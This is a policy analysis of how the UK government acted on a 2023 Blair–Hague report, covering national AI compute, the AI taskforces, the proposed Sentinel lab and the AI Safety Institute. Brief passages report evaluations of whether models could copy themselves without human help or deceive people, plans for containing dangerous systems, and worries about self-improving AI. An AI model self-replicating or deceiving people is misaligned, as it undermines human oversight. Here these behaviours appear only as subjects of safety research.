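| AI accelerators | 3,000 in 2023 | 30,000 | 6,472, plus the Cambridge extension |
| Exascale computer | 2026 | Mid-2024 | Due early 2028 |
| Money | About £900 million in the March 2023 Budget | On the scale of HS2 | £250 million for the first stage of the AIRR; later commitments of over £1 billion for the AIRR, £750 million for Edinburgh and £1.1 billion for hardware |

Britain has about a fifth as many chips as Blair and Hague asked for in June 2023, but about two-thirds of the speed, according to the makers' ratings for 16-bit arithmetic. On those ratings, Isambard-AI equals about 17,300 A100s, the chips OpenAI used for GPT-4, and Dawn equals about 2,700, for a total of 20,000.

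But GPT-4 has long been outdated as a comparison. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, 25 times as many as GPT-4. Isambard-AI would need more than eight years to perform that many. In 2025 xAI already had around 200,000 Nvidia chips at one site in Memphis, about thirty times as many chips as the AIRR had in Bristol and Cambridge. The AIRR is a good research facility, but it does not let the British state train frontier models, and 30,000 A100s would not have done so for long.

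It has worked well as a research facility. Consultants at London Economics evaluated the first stage for the government, and Salmon reports that they called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" for public infrastructure. Researchers at 43 British universities used the two machines for 414 projects, and around two-fifths of all users said that access had led to innovations, new products or new services. A companion study estimated that public spending on AI compute returned six pounds for every pound spent. That figure is less certain than the user numbers because it depends on guesses about what the same researchers would have done without the machines.

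Capacity met demand during the period that London Economics studied, but that seems to be ending. Sovereign AI, the government's investment unit, said in *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) that start-ups had sent over 200 applications in three months, for more than 67 million GPU hours. Applicants ask for more than they expect to get when a service is free, as this one is for scientists, public bodies and smaller firms, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Still, start-ups alone requested more than the 57 million hours that all 6,472 chips would provide if they ran day and night for a year.

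A forecast by the consultancy Technopolis, which Salmon also summarises, supports the same conclusion but is harder to believe. Technopolis puts Britain's present demand for AI compute at 33–40 billion H100 hours a year, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031. Supplying 33 billion hours in a year would take 3.8 million H100s running without a break. Technopolis also estimates that national facilities meet about 15 per cent of demand, but Isambard-AI and Dawn together could supply less than 0.2 per cent of 33 billion hours. Other national machines cannot fill a gap of that size, so Technopolis must be measuring different things in its two estimates, which makes them weak grounds for deciding how much computing power to buy.

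Edinburgh, meanwhile, does not yet have its computer. Builders completed the steel frame of the computer's building in September 2026, according to *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) by EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre. In its autumn newsletter, EPCC (2026) said that the competition to supply the machine had opened at the end of July. It expected a winner in early 2027 and a working service in the first quarter of 2028. That would be two years later than the Future of Compute Review recommended and more than three and a half years after Blair and Hague's deadline.

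Ministers now call it the Next National Supercomputer and have mostly stopped using the word "exascale". It will probably still reach that level, because the site will supply 24 megawatts, slightly more than Frontier used in 2022, and chips have become more efficient since. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, closed Edinburgh's existing national machine, ARCHER2, in November 2026, more than a year before its replacement arrives. Mark Parsons, EPCC's director, called the decision inexplicable.

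### Renting or owning

A sceptic could agree that researchers need more compute but question why the state should own it. Cloud companies buy more chips, install them faster and bear the loss as the chips age. In a Technopolis survey of British users, which probably over-represents users of the national machines, almost half ran their work on local or private clusters, and industry relied heavily on commercial clouds. But national facilities provided just under a third of the compute that academics used.

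Whether buying chips is cheaper than renting them depends largely on how busy they are. Renting an H100 cost around $3 an hour in 2023, or about £21,000 for a full year. Isambard-AI cost about £41,000 a chip, and electricity adds perhaps £1,600 a year at 20p a kilowatt-hour. Excluding staff costs, buying becomes cheaper after a little more than two years of constant use, or a little more than three at $2 an hour, a common rental price by 2025. A national research machine with a queue of users will normally be used enough to make buying cheaper, but a department that needs a thousand chips for six weeks would do better to rent them.

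Macon-Cooney and colleagues cared less about ownership than their talk of sovereign capability suggests. In the same report, they warned against "inflexibility discounts", the savings that governments make by signing long contracts or by buying instead of renting. They thought the freedom to change plans was usually worth more than these savings when technology moves this fast. Their demand for exascale capacity within a year was consistent with that view, but their proposal of 30,000 accelerators for a permanent national resource was less so. It was probably best to rent capacity in 2023 and 2024 while building some to own. Sunak's government built without renting much, and researchers waited until July 2025 for most of the new capacity.

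Fast depreciation strengthens the case for flexibility. Isambard-AI was the eleventh most powerful computer on the TOP500 list in November 2025 and the fifteenth a year later, while Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. A state that had spent £1.24 billion on chips in the summer of 2023 would already be thinking about replacing them. Chips run as fast as before when their ranking falls, though, and most research projects never needed the world's best machine. A three-year-old H100 can still fine-tune a model or analyse a protein. Buying some chips every year makes more sense than buying a great many at once, and the June report's regular reviews of the AIRR's size could have led to that. British governments have instead tended to announce one big machine, cancel or delay it, and then announce another.

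Waiting has some benefits. Parsons, who was disappointed by Britain's slowness, noted in the newsletter that the delay had given scientists time to rewrite much of their software for GPUs. Edinburgh will also get better chips for £750 million than it would have got for £800 million in 2025. But researchers had no exascale machine in those years, and nobody has estimated how much work they lost as a result.

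### Power and foreign chips

Electricity is a harder limit than it seemed in 2023. Macon-Cooney and colleagues mentioned that data centres had strained the grid in west London and along the M4 corridor, but they did not estimate how much power their own proposal would need. Nvidia's standard server holds eight A100s and draws up to 6.5 kilowatts, so 30,000 of the chips need about 24 megawatts before cooling. With H100s, the figure is closer to 40 megawatts. That is a large load for a university, though small by the standards of commercial AI.

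The Edinburgh site shows how the state can meet the need for power. EPCC chose a location that already had a 30-megavolt-ampere supply and its own substation, installed in 2020 as part of a regional investment deal. At full load, the new machine would draw 24 megawatts, about 14 times what Edinburgh Airport uses. At 20p a kilowatt-hour, that would cost around £42 million a year, so five years of electricity would add more than a quarter to the purchase price. The twentyfold expansion of the AIRR will be harder to power. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, so twenty times its capacity would need about 100 megawatts at the same efficiency. Chips will get more efficient, but the government still has to find sites with tens of megawatts to spare, and in much of southern England a new connection of that size takes years.

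The most direct objection to the word "sovereign" is that Britain does not make these chips. Isambard-AI depends on Nvidia and Dawn on Intel, both American companies, and Nvidia's most advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan. Britain controls a computer in Bristol in the sense that British staff run it, British law applies to it and the government decides who may use it. But others control the supply of spare parts, software updates and replacement chips.

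The location of computing power still matters a good deal. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its strongest models at the time, from all customers worldwide less than a fortnight after releasing them. Andy Hazell, who works with users of the Bristol machine, called this "a warning shot" (Hazell 2026, in *UK Sovereign AI*). Customers who used the models over the internet lost access at once. If a foreign government refused to sell Britain any more chips, the damage would be serious but gradual, because the chips already in Bristol would keep working for years. Ministers would have time to negotiate or find another supplier.

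Owning the hardware does not by itself give Britain a good model to run on it. In SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*, Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting distinguishes "operational sovereignty", which a business can get from secure domestic hosting and open-weight models, from "strategic sovereignty", which it lacks while foreign companies own the most capable models. Magimay sells advice on the subject, but the distinction is useful. Public computers in Bristol, Cambridge and Edinburgh provide operational sovereignty. MPs on the science committee were concerned about the remaining dependence, and warned in 2026 that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technology.

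Macon-Cooney and colleagues doubted that Britain should rely only on buying more chips from abroad, and asked for an outside review of semiconductor strategy within six months. The reviewers would consider whether to subsidise British capacity even if the chips it produced were not the best. Macon-Cooney and colleagues also wanted the government to use its supercomputer purchases to support British industry. In February, Macon-Cooney and colleagues had praised the advance market commitment used by the Vaccine Taskforce, which is a promise to buy a product before it is ready.

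The government has now applied that method to chips. On 8 December 2026 it awarded £146.8 million to three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, to supply hardware for the national research computers under an advance market commitment, according to Business Quarter's *Britain awards £146.8m in AI hardware contracts* (2026). The same day, the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026) listed the award as part of wider spending on chip start-ups, research and training.

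These contracts give Britain some protection against losing its American suppliers, if the chips work. Nvidia's position depends partly on nearly two decades of software that researchers already know, and they will rewrite their programs only for a chip that is much better. Britain has no factory that can make the most advanced chips, so British designs for them still have to be manufactured abroad. A foreign company can also buy the designer, as SoftBank bought Graphcore. The government could attach conditions on ownership to its contracts, but these would deter some of the investors that young chip firms need.

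## The proposal for an AI taskforce reporting to the Prime Minister

In their June 2023 report, Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted an AI taskforce to decide how many chips the AI Research Resource needed, among other jobs. The government already had one, the Foundation Model Taskforce. Ministers had mentioned it in March, in an update of their foreign and defence policy, and gave it £100 million on 24 April. The report came out seven weeks later and asked ministers to change the taskforce's powers.

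The best-known request was already close to government policy. Ministers had promised in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* that the taskforce would report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. The June recommendation mentions only the Prime Minister.

### What the June report asked for

A minister can give orders only within one department, while a Prime Minister can settle a dispute between several. Macon-Cooney and colleagues therefore wanted the head of the taskforce to answer to Sunak, who would give it his personal backing and shield it from the usual Whitehall processes. They also asked for:

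- the legal freedoms of the Vaccine Taskforce, through legislation if necessary, so that the unit could build infrastructure quickly;
- the right to recruit its own team instead of inheriting existing units;
- an urgent review of its £100 million, which was less than a tenth of what Google DeepMind spent each year;
- strong protection from the Treasury's normal methods of approving spending;
- one-year "tours of duty" in government for technical experts and executives from AI companies, with senior officials going the other way.

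The Treasury mainly assesses proposals through business cases, in which officials set out a proposal's expected costs and benefits and compare it with the alternatives. Macon-Cooney and colleagues thought, as they had in February, that such tests were unsuited to research. They wanted the taskforce to work more like an Advanced Research Projects Agency, modelled on the American defence agency whose programme managers fund risky projects largely on their own judgement.

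Macon-Cooney and colleagues accepted the comparison with the Vaccine Taskforce only in part. Both units had to work fast, prepare for an uncertain future and cooperate closely with private companies. But the Vaccine Taskforce knew from the start that it had to buy vaccines as soon as possible, whereas nobody could say in 2023 what an AI taskforce ought to buy. They feared that an early decision would tie the AI taskforce to the assumptions of that year.

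They proposed two phases. In the first, staff would look for areas where the taskforce could be useful and could start investing in some of them. The staff would then take a list of priorities to the Prime Minister for approval and pursue those using the Vaccine Taskforce's approach, keeping part of the budget for further exploration. Throughout, the unit would aim to bring about safe AI under democratic control and to get AI into use for the public good.

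Macon-Cooney and colleagues also pointed out that the Vaccine Taskforce had little need of other departments, because it dealt mostly with laboratories and drug companies. An AI taskforce would depend heavily on other departments, which run the hospitals, schools and benefit offices that would use the technology. They admitted that this would be "a challenge", and their own proposal makes it harder. A unit that skips Whitehall's procedures can sign contracts quickly, but it can't make the NHS use what it has bought. Officials elsewhere also have little reason to help colleagues who are exempt from rules they must follow themselves. The Prime Minister's authority would help, but no Prime Minister has time to settle every dispute.

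### Ian Hogarth's appointment and the rules he worked under

On 18 June, five days after the report, the government named Ian Hogarth as the taskforce's chair. Hogarth had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural. Since 2018 he had written an annual report on the state of AI with Nathan Benaich, who sat on the June report's launch panel. According to Tech Monitor, he had criticised how fast companies were developing advanced AI.

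The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* said that Hogarth would report to Sunak and the Technology Secretary, then Chloe Smith, as ministers had promised in April. It added that he would have the "same agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce. Delegated authority is permission to make decisions or commit money without asking for approval each time.

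In September, the newly renamed Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wrote in a note at the end of its first progress report that it "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". The taskforce was part of DSIT, and DSIT's most senior official was its accounting officer, who answers to Parliament for how the department spends its money. The Treasury controlled the taskforce's spending as it did any other departmental spending.

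| Request in June 2023 | What Sunak's government did |
|---|---|
| Head reports directly to the Prime Minister | Hogarth reported to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary |
| Vaccine Taskforce freedoms, by legislation if needed | Ministers promised "delegated authority" but did not legislate |
| Protection from Treasury business cases | Normal Treasury controls |
| Freedom to build its own team | Hogarth hired researchers from outside government |
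| More than £100 million | Still £100 million in September |
| Exploration before a fixed mission | Safety research from the start |
| Tours of duty for industry experts | A few short appointments |

Hogarth's formal position was more like that of the Vaccine Taskforce's chair, Kate Bingham, than the September note suggests. Her taskforce also belonged to a department, in its case the business department, whose top official answered for its spending. Bingham reported to Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, and a panel of ministers approved the taskforce's large purchases quickly. Hogarth's note describes no similar arrangement for quick approval. This probably mattered little in 2023, because his taskforce mostly needed researchers, whose salaries cost far less than a laboratory or a supercomputer. It would have mattered more if his taskforce had tried to build infrastructure, as ministers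 had originally intended.

### From British capability to safety research

In April ministers had wanted the taskforce mainly to build British capability. They planned to spend its money on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services, and they expected the first pilots within six months. Safety was already part of the plan. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called safe and reliable models "the greatest capability we can develop".

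By the time Hogarth took over, safety research was the taskforce's priority. Sunak had announced earlier in June that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety, and the taskforce needed results to present there. On 7 September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Donelan explained in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) that the new name reflected its role in evaluating the risks of the most advanced systems. Formally, it kept two other jobs, strengthening British AI capability and finding uses for AI in the public sector. But in its September announcement, carried by BusinessCloud, the government put off building the capacity for both to "the coming months", although the six months allowed for the first pilots ended in October.

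Hogarth's most urgent problem was finding people. When he arrived, DSIT employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience and had paused his PhD to join in April. Rajkumar had also co-written the February report with six others. Hogarth measured progress by the research team's combined years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from 3 to 50 in his first 11 weeks, and Hogarth (2023) gave it as 150 in the second progress report, on 30 October. The measure is crude, since it counts twenty people with one year's experience the same as two people with ten. But the recruits had worked at organisations such as DeepMind, Microsoft and the Center for AI Safety, and Jade Leung came from OpenAI, where she had led work on the governance of advanced AI. Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, became research director and kept his university post.

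In that second report, the Frontier AI Taskforce called recruitment its hardest challenge, because pay for machine-learning researchers had "ballooned". It could instead offer them the purpose of forming the first team inside a G7 government able to evaluate the risks of frontier models. It also partnered with 11 outside organisations. ARC Evals, for example, tested whether models could copy themselves and adapt without human help, and Apollo Research studied whether models could deceive people. For the summit, the taskforce planned ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Several large AI companies had promised in June to give it early access to their models, but at the end of October it was still working with them to secure this.

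The government had done almost the opposite of what Macon-Cooney and colleagues advised, by immediately giving the taskforce a narrow mission and a deadline for showing results. In the short run this worked well. A clear purpose helped Hogarth attract researchers he could not pay at market rates, and the summit gave companies a reason to cooperate.

As a result, the rest of the remit got little attention. In November ministers turned the safety work into the AI Safety Institute (AISI). Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the work of finding public-sector uses and strengthening British capability stayed in DSIT. Blair and Hague had wanted one powerful unit to pursue safety and adoption together, and that unit lasted less than five months under its chair.

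### The AI Council, the Office for AI and advice to Number 10

Macon-Cooney and colleagues also wanted to change who advised ministers. They argued that the people who understood the most advanced AI worked in companies, and that British institutions had neglected neural networks until about 2013. They compared senior AI academics to the biochemists of the 1940s, whose approach to understanding life soon gave way to molecular biology. They wanted the government to dissolve the AI Council and prioritise "meaningful input from leading global tech companies".

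The AI Council held its last meeting on 21 June, eight days after the report. According to its minutes (AI Council, 2023), an official presented a plan to replace the council with individual experts, whom DSIT would consult as needed. Officials are unlikely to have drawn up this plan in so short a time. The UK government's *AI Council* (2023) announced the closure on 7 July. In it, ministers said that they had promised in March to review the council's role, and that members' terms of up to three years were ending.

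The criticism of the council was only partly fair. The council did not anticipate ChatGPT, but it reacted quickly, with a memo on language models dated December 2022. It also had links to industry, as its 20 members included Lila Ibrahim of DeepMind, Marc Warner of the London AI company Faculty, and Adrian Joseph of BT.

Ministers were slow to replace the AI Council. In July they said DSIT was setting up a wider group of advisers, but in late October the minister Paul Scully still spoke of the group in the future tense, in Parallel Parliament's *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023). Wendy Hall, a former member of the council, told UK Parliament she could not say whether Britain had "a functioning AI strategy", because she no longer had an official role. Computer Weekly reported that the advisory board of the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation also closed that September.

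The taskforce's own advisory board filled part of the gap. It was there to guide the taskforce, whereas the AI Council had also advised on skills, data ethics and regulation. The board's first seven members included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Paul Christiano, who had led a team at OpenAI working to make language models follow human intentions. Three came from national security, among them the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ. None of the seven worked for a company that built frontier models, so ministers did not closely follow the June report's advice on membership.

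Macon-Cooney and colleagues proposed a bigger role for the Office for AI, the officials in charge of the national AI strategy. They thought the government should rehearse several possible futures instead of relying on one forecast. The office would recruit specialists in fields from computer science to crisis response, and run scenario exercises with every department. It would also poll a panel of outside experts and publish their answers, as the University of Chicago's business school does with economists.

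Ministers instead folded the Office for Artificial Intelligence into a larger AI Policy Directorate in DSIT, and dropped its name in February 2024. The office explained on its web page that AI had become central to the whole department's work. Donelan told Parliament that she was strengthening the team, according to UKAuthority. Other units took on some of the thinking about the future. In September 2023 DSIT set up a central function to monitor AI risks, and the next month the Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030, but neither was a programme of exercises with every department.

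Macon-Cooney and colleagues also wanted Number 10 and DSIT to share a science and technology team, starting with AI. Sunak does not seem to have created one, but he did connect the two. Ollie Ilott, who ran the domestic side of his private office, became the taskforce's director, and Matt Clifford, his representative for the summit, became vice-chair of its advisory board. Number 10's data scientists also helped provide computing power for the taskforce's researchers. These links depended on individuals, and Clifford left within days of the summit.

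### Advice from companies and the risk of capture

The tours of duty would have created an obvious risk of regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the companies it should be overseeing. An engineer on a year's leave from an AI company knows that the company will pay their salary afterwards, and may own shares in it. Even a scrupulous engineer is likely to bring the company's view of which risks are serious and which rules are practical.

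Macon-Cooney and colleagues saw the problem and proposed a code of conduct, which they said must not be onerous: "Months-long processes and extensive paperwork trails are the enemy." They were right to worry about delay, since three months of checks would use up a quarter of a one-year tour. But ministers would still have to decide what to do about someone with a large shareholding, and which decisions a visiting executive should stay out of.

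They gave a better answer elsewhere in the report, arguing that the state should do its own frontier research partly to gain "non-conflicting expertise". Under this plan, the government would rely on companies' experts until it had enough of its own. But it would depend on companies most in the first few years, when it would also be making its first decisions about how to oversee them.

The government's rules were stricter than a light code. Hogarth said he had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups through Plural, according to Tech Monitor. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. DSIT's normal policy on conflicts of interest and the civil service rules on jobs after leaving government applied to everyone the taskforce appointed. The research team still grew quickly, which weakens the claim that ordinary procedures would keep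 experts out. But the taskforce had unusual advantages, including the Prime Minister's personal interest in its work.

Rules about shareholdings do not make a tester less dependent on AI companies for access to their models. The taskforce had no legal power to demand a model, so it could examine an unreleased one only if the developer agreed. A tester in that position has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, even if nobody on its team has ever worked for one.

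The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). It also thought the government had taken too narrow a view of AI safety. Computer Weekly reported that after ministers replied, the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, complained that they had done too little to guard against capture in key public bodies.

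Sunak's government made some short appointments that resembled tours of duty, and the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee used that phrase for Clifford's work on the summit. The year-long fellowship for AI engineers that Labour announced in 2025 is closer to the proposal. But Meta, which pays for it, also makes open models of the kind the fellows will build on. A code of conduct would have to cover conflicts of interest like this.

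### Andy Burnham's AI Taskforce of 2026

Three years after Hogarth's appointment, Andy Burnham set up a second AI taskforce. Burnham, who succeeded Starmer as Prime Minister in July 2026, broke up DSIT and moved responsibility for AI strategy to the centre of government, as the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* set out on 22 July. Two days later he named Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, as chair of the taskforce. The taskforce is part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines Number 10 with the core of the Cabinet Office.

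Vallance reports directly to Burnham, as Blair and Hague had wanted the head of the first taskforce to do. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) says the taskforce itself reports to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, and to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who attends Cabinet. Hogarth also reported to the technology secretary, but the Institute of Directors' *After DSIT where does UK tech policy go from here* notes that Britain no longer has a dedicated one.

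Burnham's government again used the Vaccine Taskforce as a model and credited Vallance with leading it, but Bingham was its chair. Vallance had pressed for its creation and helped set it up. The announcement does not mention a budget, new legislation or any exemption from Treasury controls.

The new taskforce's purpose is very different from the one Hogarth pursued. Burnham asked it to direct the government's AI strategy, improve public services and increase growth across the country, which is much closer to what ministers had planned in April 2023, before the summit became the priority. Safety research belongs to AISI, since renamed the AI Security Institute, which moved into the same office but remains a separate body. This separation should prevent a repeat of 2023, when one small team had to do everything and put off the work on public services. Ilott, who directed the first taskforce,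 will lead the new one's officials, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, called the reorganisation a mistake. Burnham gave the Government Digital Service, which includes the government's own AI incubator, to the culture department. The taskforce therefore has to get departments to use AI without controlling the main team that builds digital tools for them. Dunlop also pointed out that the Digital Service had struggled to change other departments even when it was part of the Cabinet Office. Macon-Cooney and colleagues had foreseen this problem, writing that an AI taskforce would need far more help from Whitehall than the Vaccine Taskforce did.

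The value of reporting directly to the Prime Minister also depends on the Prime Minister's interest in AI, and Britain has had three prime ministers since the June report. Burnham's own emphasis changed within months. On 30 November, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and announced a Cabinet committee, which he would chair, to deal with both the opportunities and the risks of AI. The committee may help Vallance more than his reporting line does, because its decisions bind every department.

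## The proposal for a national AI safety laboratory, called Sentinel

The main safety proposal of the June 2023 report was Sentinel, a lasting national laboratory that would test advanced AI systems, study how they work and find ways to control them. Macon-Cooney and colleagues also wanted a stronger taskforce. Less than five months later, Sunak's government opened the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which does some of the work proposed for Sentinel, with far less money and no authority over AI companies.

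### How two February proposals became one laboratory

The February report contained two ideas for public AI research. The first was an elite laboratory, modelled on OpenAI and DeepMind, that would build language models for public services. The second was a "multilateral scientific effort at the forefront of AI", led by Britain, which would keep the technology safe and under liberal democratic control. Macon-Cooney and colleagues cited as precedents the International Space Station, the particle physics laboratory CERN near Geneva, and ITER, the fusion reactor that more than thirty countries are building in southern France. They thought AI research, like high-energy physics, now needed skilled engineers, huge machines and billions of pounds, so scattered university groups could no longer compete.

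Between the two reports, James Phillips, a co-author of both, published the essay *Securing Liberal Democratic Control of AGI through UK Leadership* in his newsletter. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do any intellectual task a human can.) The June report cites the essay as a source on the state's shortage of computing power, and its chapter proposing Sentinel has a similar title, "UK Leadership to Create Safe, Democratically Controlled AI".

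Phillips explained his worries more fully that October in *Mind games*, an article for The Spectator (Phillips, 2023). As an adviser in Number 10, he had talked to researchers at AI companies, some of whom were frightened by what they were building. He argued that the companies knew the risks but could not slow down, because each feared becoming irrelevant. He criticised their safety tests because the companies chose their own testers and tested models only after building them. He wanted an independent body to audit models before release, and raised the possibility of developing AI in an international laboratory so that no single company controlled it. "Democratic control" therefore covered the ownership of powerful AI as well as its safety.

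In June, Macon-Cooney and colleagues combined the two February ideas and reversed the order. They proposed that Britain open a national laboratory at once and invite other countries to join, instead of negotiating a joint project first. They argued that competition gave companies little reason to put safety first, and that a company with advanced AI could become more powerful than the state. They also thought officials could not regulate AI systems without understanding them.

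They summed up this last point as "regulation is research; research is regulation". An aircraft inspector can rely on established physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of what a large AI model will do, and researchers keep finding new abilities in models that are already on sale. A regulator without its own scientists would have to copy its tests from the companies or use outdated ones.

### What Sentinel would have done

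Sentinel's staff would have concentrated on the most capable models of the day. They would have developed ways to test these models and to interpret them, which means working out from a model's internal calculations why it behaves as it does. They would also have designed methods for containing dangerous systems and written regulatory proposals alongside the research. Sentinel would have kept some of its tests secret, because Macon-Cooney and colleagues foresaw that models trained on much of the internet might already have seen published tests and their answers.

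Macon-Cooney and colleagues also wanted the laboratory to keep Britain and its partners close to the cutting edge of AI and to give their governments advice they could trust. Its scientists might, for example, judge whether superintelligent systems were likely within two years and, if so, help coordinate a slowdown. They would study frontier AI without advancing it, unless safety improved too.

The laboratory's remaining task was to look for alternatives to large language models. Companies were putting most of their money into the designs that were easiest to sell, and Macon-Cooney and colleagues worried that those designs might be hard to protect from misuse. They wanted the state to fund algorithms that people could understand and control, and that might match language models if scaled up.

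An algorithm that matched the best language models would be hard to reconcile with the rule against pushing the frontier, because it would be a major commercial discovery and companies would quickly try to make it more powerful. Macon-Cooney and colleagues allowed advances that came with better safety, but did not say who would decide whether the safety gain was large enough.

### The four red lines

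Macon-Cooney and colleagues set four conditions that they called red lines. If the government crossed any of them, they expected the laboratory to fail:

- enough money to work at the cutting edge, and the freedom to form partnerships with companies quickly;
- freedom of action similar to that of the research funder ARIA, including the freedom to recruit the best technical staff;
- a technical expert in charge, such as the leader of a frontier AI company's laboratory;
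- strong information security, to keep dangerous models from hostile states and to contain systems that might be dangerous themselves.

The report used DeepMind as the yardstick for Sentinel's funding. DeepMind had spent roughly £1 billion a year before it merged with Google's other main AI laboratory in April 2023, and most of that would have gone on salaries and computing. The report did not ask for exactly £1 billion, but it argued that funding nothing would be better than funding a laboratory too small to matter globally. A budget of £1 billion would have been about 5 per cent of the £20 billion that the government planned to spend on all research and development in 2024–25.

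Blair and Hague's own evidence points to a lower budget for Sentinel. They praised Mila, a publicly supported institute in Montreal that ranked 22nd in the world for highly cited AI papers despite its fairly small budget. Mila did not train models to rival GPT-4, but Sentinel would not have needed to either. DeepMind's budget paid for building frontier systems, which costs far more than testing them.

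### How companies and other countries would take part

A laboratory can examine a commercial model closely only if it has access to it. Macon-Cooney and colleagues suggested that companies could at first pledge to hand over their models' code and other details, and might receive public data for training new models in return. If enough countries supported the approach, disclosure could become a legal duty, and international legislation could make membership compulsory for companies above a certain size.

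Blair and Hague also proposed requiring companies to put their strongest models through Sentinel's tests before selling them to participating governments. This would need much less diplomacy, because Britain could do it alone by writing the requirement into its own contracts. It would not stop a company from selling a dangerous model to everyone else, but it would give the company a commercial reason to cooperate.

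Other countries could join Sentinel on generous terms. Unrelated political disputes had affected British and Swiss access to Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted Britain to promise that it would never use Sentinel membership as leverage in such disputes or charge foreign members extra. They thought Britain was the natural host because Google DeepMind had drawn so many researchers to London. They expected the American government to hesitate over public-sector research and thought the EU lacked the technical community needed.

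Blair and Hague wanted Sentinel to provide the "brain" of an international AI regulator within five years. They modelled the regulator on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. They described Sentinel itself, more loosely, as "a version of CERN for AI".

### AISI's founding and the companies' promises

Sunak announced the new institute on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan's (2023) statement to the House of Lords. It opened a week later, on the second day of the Bletchley summit, and took over the Frontier AI Taskforce's researchers and its chair, Ian Hogarth. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* named the United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind among the institute's first partners.

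DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave AISI the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would test advanced systems, do basic safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. DSIT stated that AISI was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would take no responsibility for a company's decision to release one. DSIT also accepted that tests might fail to find the limits of what a model could do.

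Ministers had adopted Sentinel's research role but not its route to becoming a regulator. There is a reasonable case for separating the two. In aviation, accident investigators work apart from the authority that can ground an airline, partly so that pilots and engineers will speak to them freely. An AI company may likewise show more to a tester that cannot punish it. But Macon-Cooney and colleagues had wanted the testers' knowledge to shape binding rules, and in 2023 Britain had no regulator for advanced models that could use it that way.

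Access to companies' AI models depended on their promises. On 12 June 2023, the day before the Sentinel proposal came out, Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. The promise was loose enough that a company could keep it by sharing a model a few days before everyone else got it, or by letting testers send questions without seeing the model's workings. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading companies had still not let AISI test a model before release.

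Cooperation improved later that year. In November and December AISI and its American counterpart published the results of joint tests they had run on new Anthropic and OpenAI models before release. By the end of 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models. In 2026 it received early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, which were unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, consider such access valuable for national security and economic growth. They write that the aim with Mythos was to find vulnerabilities before the models entered the critical infrastructure that Britain relies on.

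### AISI compared with the design

The AI Security Institute, as AISI has called itself since 2025, published figures for its money and staff that allow a fairly direct comparison.

| | Sentinel, as proposed in June 2023 | AISI by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remit | Test, interpret and control advanced AI; become the core of a regulator | Test models, research safety and advise governments |
| Yearly budget | About £1 billion as a yardstick | £66 million |
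| Staff | Leading scientists, with legal, economic and philosophical experts | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams |
| Leadership | A technical expert, such as the head of a frontier laboratory | A former government adviser and entrepreneur, with technical experts below him |
| Compute | Enough to work at the cutting edge | Priority use of public supercomputers |
| Legal position | ARIA-like freedoms, by legislation if needed | Part of the Cabinet Office, with no power to demand a model |
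| Access to models | Code and other details, by pledge and perhaps later by law | Testing before release, by agreement |
| Alternative algorithms | A core objective | Not a listed research area; grants for work on making AI behave as intended |
| Other countries | Could join the laboratory itself | Work with AISI through a network of separate institutes |

AISI's budget is about a fifteenth of DeepMind's 2023 budget. The gap in resources is smaller than the gap in budgets, because AISI can use public computers without buying them. AISI says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing power, but this includes the national supercomputer programme, whose Edinburgh machine will not be working until 2028. In 2023, DSIT promised to keep AISI's funding at its 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, as long as AISI could show that it still needed the money. Few British research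 bodies get such a long commitment, and it came close to the seven- to ten-year budgets that Blair and Hague had wanted in February.

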